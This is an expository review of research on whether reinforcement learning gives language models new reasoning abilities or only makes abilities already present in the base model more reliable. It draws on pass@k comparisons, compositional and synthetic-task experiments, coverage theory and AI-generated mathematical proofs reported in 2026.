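Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will nearly always fail an ordinary test, which allows only one. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%.

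| Chance of success per attempt | Within 16 attempts | Within 256 attempts | Within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

Researchers compare pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after RL. If the trained model still solves more problems however many attempts both models get, RL has probably added capabilities. If the base model catches up as k grows, it could already solve those problems, and RL only made its correct answers more frequent.

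RL can even lower pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts. Suppose a base model gets each of two problems right 5% of the time, and after RL it gets one right 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up with their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. They tested mathematics with Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They gave each model up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test. They also tested programming and problems with images.

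The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

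More training widened the gap. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues suggest that RL has trouble exploring because the model's attempts follow patterns learned in pretraining, and attempts that depart from those patterns are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Distillation does not have this problem. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts each was given, so a network of that size could still gain new abilities.

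The researchers also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. These answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, which suggests that the base model could have written them. But perplexity is based on the average loss per token, so it can miss a single unlikely but crucial step. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.009 to the average loss of a 1,000-token answer, but makes the answer 10,000 times less likely than if that token had been certain.

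Even if Yue and colleagues are right, better RL methods could bring large improvements for some time without adding any ability to the base model. In the table, the base model could solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, while 150 steps of RL raised its score on one attempt only from 10% to 25%, about a quarter of the possible gain. All six RL algorithms compared in the paper left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's score on one attempt and the base model's score on 256.

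### Lucky guesses and short training

One objection is that a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Base models may benefit more from lucky guesses because their answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the correct attempts at the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, the base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23. On AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Of the hardest problems left, the base model had solved five of six by valid reasoning (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model four of six. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because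 a program has to pass every test.

A more serious objection is that the base models' lead was often tiny. On the 821 problems, models trained with three of the six algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. On another mathematics test, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model, which had already solved 96% of the problems, leaving little room for improvement. These results fit the claim that RL did not much extend the range of problems the models could solve, but not the claim that it always narrows that range.

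The training was also short and repetitive. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that such overtraining in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can lower pass@256 even while a model learns to solve new problems. The paper tracked individual problems through training and found that some that had been out of reach became solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When RL updates came only from the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

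Some of the newly solved problems may have been solved by chance. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, but it might solve the problem in another 256 without having improved. The rise in total pass@256 is better evidence of improvement, because chance should produce about as many losses as gains.

Nvidia's 2025 ProRL study tested whether much longer RL training would let a model solve new problems. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the study concluded that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept expanding what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some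 unfamiliar tasks, but that progress levelled off on others. The survey suggests that results often conflict because base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

The choice of tasks seems to matter as much as the length of training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the argument that new abilities require both unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. Time alone is evidently not enough, since in Yue and colleagues' experiment, more training on the same 2,000 problems made the model worse when it had 256 attempts at a problem.

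### Combining old skills into new ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task whose solution a model was unlikely to have seen. They invented functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it, and gave them meaningless names. A blogger's 2025 walkthrough with the same title describes the training. The model first learned each function separately, with its definition in the prompt. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked the model for the result of one function, or of several applied in turn.

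RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. But once the RL training included some problems that combined two functions, the model could also solve problems that combined more functions than it had practised. Next-token training on the model's own correct attempts did not have this effect.

On problems with one function, and to some extent with two, the model without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead even after many attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier negative results came from tests on which the base model already did well.

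The skill also carried over to Countdown, a task in which a model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. RL on strings improved performance on Countdown, but only if the model had already learned the basic skills it requires. A developer might therefore need RL on only some tasks, provided that pretraining supplies the basic skills for the rest.

Other studies also found that practising skills separately is not enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each problem needing only one of the two. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most cases where a problem required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*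 (2026) found that training on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them, but that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. It tested models on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After training on worked examples of two-part chains, a model learned through RL to solve chains of three to five parts. A model without such examples did not improve, although it could do each part separately. The results may conflict because of the models' earlier training. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan's team started with a large pretrained model, which may have learned to combine steps from ordinary text.

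Another account does without a new skill of combination. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes individual steps more reliable, which allows the model to complete chains of steps that it could not complete before. Suppose a model gets each arithmetic operation right 70% of the time. It then solves a problem with 12 operations in 1.4% of attempts, often enough for RL to work. If RL on such problems raises accuracy per operation to 90%, the effect on longer problems is much larger:

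| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 70% | 90% |
| 12 operations, one attempt | 1.4% | 28% |
| 20 operations, one attempt | 0.08% | 12% |
| 20 operations, within 128 attempts | 10% | 100% |

After RL, the model can solve most of the long problems it couldn't solve before, even though it has learned no new operation. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a "new capability" means a new basic step or the ability to solve more problems. The number of solvable problems is the better guide to whether progress continues.

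*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) fits this account. It finds that RL changes which answers a model gives without changing how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic. This makes it less likely that RL teaches a model a new understanding of arithmetic, but RL could still help the model use what it knows more reliably.

### Building shortcuts from simple steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues tried to observe RL creating a new method. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which one symbol can stand for a longer string, such as b for dff. The pretraining text consisted of chains of single replacements. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol in at most 256 tokens and earned a reward only if the final symbol was right.

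For all but the easiest problems, the usual step-by-step solution was too long for this limit, so the model had to combine several replacements into one step. For example, if ae can become c and bc can become a, the model can go directly from bae to a.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level and none at the two hardest. After RL, the model could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. Its early successes used single replacements, and valid shortcuts outnumbered these only after about 12,500 rounds of training. The researchers could check every step, so they know that the model had not simply exploited flaws in the reward.

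RL found more valid shortcuts than next-token training on the model's successful attempts, because RL also learned from failed attempts. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and next-token training teaches the model to repeat it. RL makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts at the same problem than in successful ones.

But when the pretraining text rarely contained several reductions in a row, RL never reliably produced shortcuts, even if the total share of reductions was the same. In this experiment, RL built new procedures, but only from parts that the base model had already started to put together.

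The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After initial training on single steps, it rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 such problems within 16 attempts. In nine circuits, it also applied a simplification that no training problem had required, and it did so correctly in seven.

This is good evidence that RL can create methods that a base model almost never uses. It is weaker evidence that RL makes new problems solvable, because much of the difficulty came from the limit on length. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of the same problems by a longer method.

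### Training just beyond the base model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) investigated when RL extends a model's capabilities. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL to problems of various lengths and gave the models 128 attempts at each test problem. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

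On problems as long as those in pretraining, RL raised the score for one attempt but not for 128, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL helped most when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than in pretraining. The model then also solved more problems with 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which it could solve before. The largest gain at 128 attempts was 42 points. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce this benefit.

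The researchers call the useful range of problems, those the base model sometimes solves, its "edge of competence". They propose remeasuring this range as the model improves and choosing harder problems each time. If this keeps working, the base model limits only which problems RL can start with. The experiment doesn't show how many rounds are possible.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining text covered a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The pretraining text contained only very simple problems about the new setting, while RL included harder ones. When the simple problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems about the new setting. When they made up 1%, the model could solve even the longest problems after RL.

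This result partly supports both sides. RL can produce an ability that was absent from pretraining, but only if pretraining included simple parts of it often enough. For these models, 1% was roughly 100 million tokens, and RL might never be able to build on much rarer knowledge. The threshold could be different for larger models, which learn more from each example.

Mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, can supply the missing parts. Developers continue next-token prediction on text closer to the RL tasks. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the longest problems. Models did best with mostly mid-training and a little RL when the test problems were only slightly longer than those in pretraining, but did better with more RL when the problems were much longer.

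Yue and colleagues tested large models on kinds of mathematics and code that are common in pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why Yue's team found that RL extended the models' abilities so little, whereas studies of unfamiliar artificial tasks found that it extended them more. This is plausible, but the artificial tasks have simple rules and reliable checkers, so RL may extend a model's abilities less on real problems.

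### Why coverage matters more than average loss

The base model's role depends on whether it gives good answers enough probability for later training to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop a theory of this. They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker chooses the best, and define

Cov_N = the probability that p₀(y|x) / p(y|x) ≥ N

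where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the source of the training text, p₀ the source's probability for that answer, and p the model's. Cov_N is therefore the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. A low value means good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, and researchers think that RL also needs some form of it.

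Average loss can hide large differences in coverage. Suppose that every problem has exactly one acceptable answer, and compare two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right answer | 13.5% on every problem | 100% on nine problems in ten, 1 in 485 million on the tenth |
| Average loss per answer | 2 | 2 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 13.5% | 90% |
| Solved within 256 attempts | nearly 100% | 90% |
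| Cov_256 | 0 | 10% |

Model B scores much higher on an ordinary test. But RL could improve model A on every problem, whereas it would have almost no successes to reinforce on the problems model B fails. The two models have the same loss because loss depends on the average log ratio between p₀ and p. Coverage instead depends on how often that ratio is extremely large.

Loss does put a limit on how bad coverage can be. For N of at least e, Chen and colleagues prove that

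Cov_N ≤ D_KL / ln(N/e)

where D_KL is the reducible loss for a whole answer. For both invented models, the formula says only that Cov_256 is at most 44%. For long answers it often says nothing. If the reducible loss is 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total of 10, and the limit is above 100%.

Next-token prediction often does better than this limit suggests. When the team trained models on a path-finding task, the total reducible loss grew with the length of the answer, but coverage did not get worse. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, coverage improves faster than loss as training text grows. But in one training run, coverage got worse while the loss was still falling. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest loss may therefore choose a worse starting point for RL.

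The theory suggests that small improvements in pretraining can matter a lot for RL. If the loss on a 1,000-token solution falls by 0.007 per token, the solution becomes about 1,000 times as likely, because 0.007 × 1,000 is about the natural logarithm of 1,000. A solution that RL would almost never have found might then appear often enough to be rewarded. But the same fall in loss could come from better prediction of wording or layout, with no effect on the chance of a correct solution. Coverage would distinguish the two cases, but we can't generally measure it because we don't know the true probabilities of text.

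Chen and colleagues also assume that the source of the training text gives good answers to the task with reasonable probability. This is fair for school mathematics, but it doesn't hold for an unsolved problem, where a model has to assemble the answer from steps that the text covers separately.

### Proofs that no human had written

In 2026, AI systems solved many such problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many candidates.

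Later that month, OpenAI's AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture says roughly that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. Mathematicians had previously proved the conjecture only in two dimensions, and the new proof covers all dimensions.

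Nobody had written these proofs before, so the training text can't have contained them, and such systems can therefore do more than repeat solutions people have already found. The proofs are still compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim that RL keeps a model within what its base model could produce with enough attempts, because even a base model gives some probability to proofs that nobody has written.

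The systems also used a lot of computation at run time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. In July, Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* described a proof for which the prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of finding the key idea, there would be a 47% chance that at least one found it. If correct proofs can be recognised reliably, run-time computation can turn a rare success into a result, whether that success comes from pretraining or from RL.

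RL contributes to these systems too. In an interview with Scientific American, members of the OpenAI team that built a model for olympiad mathematics said they trained it with RL and, towards the end, also gave it more time to think. As with earlier reasoning models, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or for this problem. This suggests its abilities carried over from other tasks, but they could have come from either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

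In August, OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics, but earlier models may have been able to find some of the proofs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two other models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. He describes a backlog of proofs that models could already find once someone asked the right question. Sol and Fable were finished models, though, so their success doesn't show that a base model could have done the same.

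With the October results, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute it used, and the number of problems it attempted. None of these show how often the base model would have found the same proofs with the same number of tokens, or how much each stage of training improved the chance of finding them.
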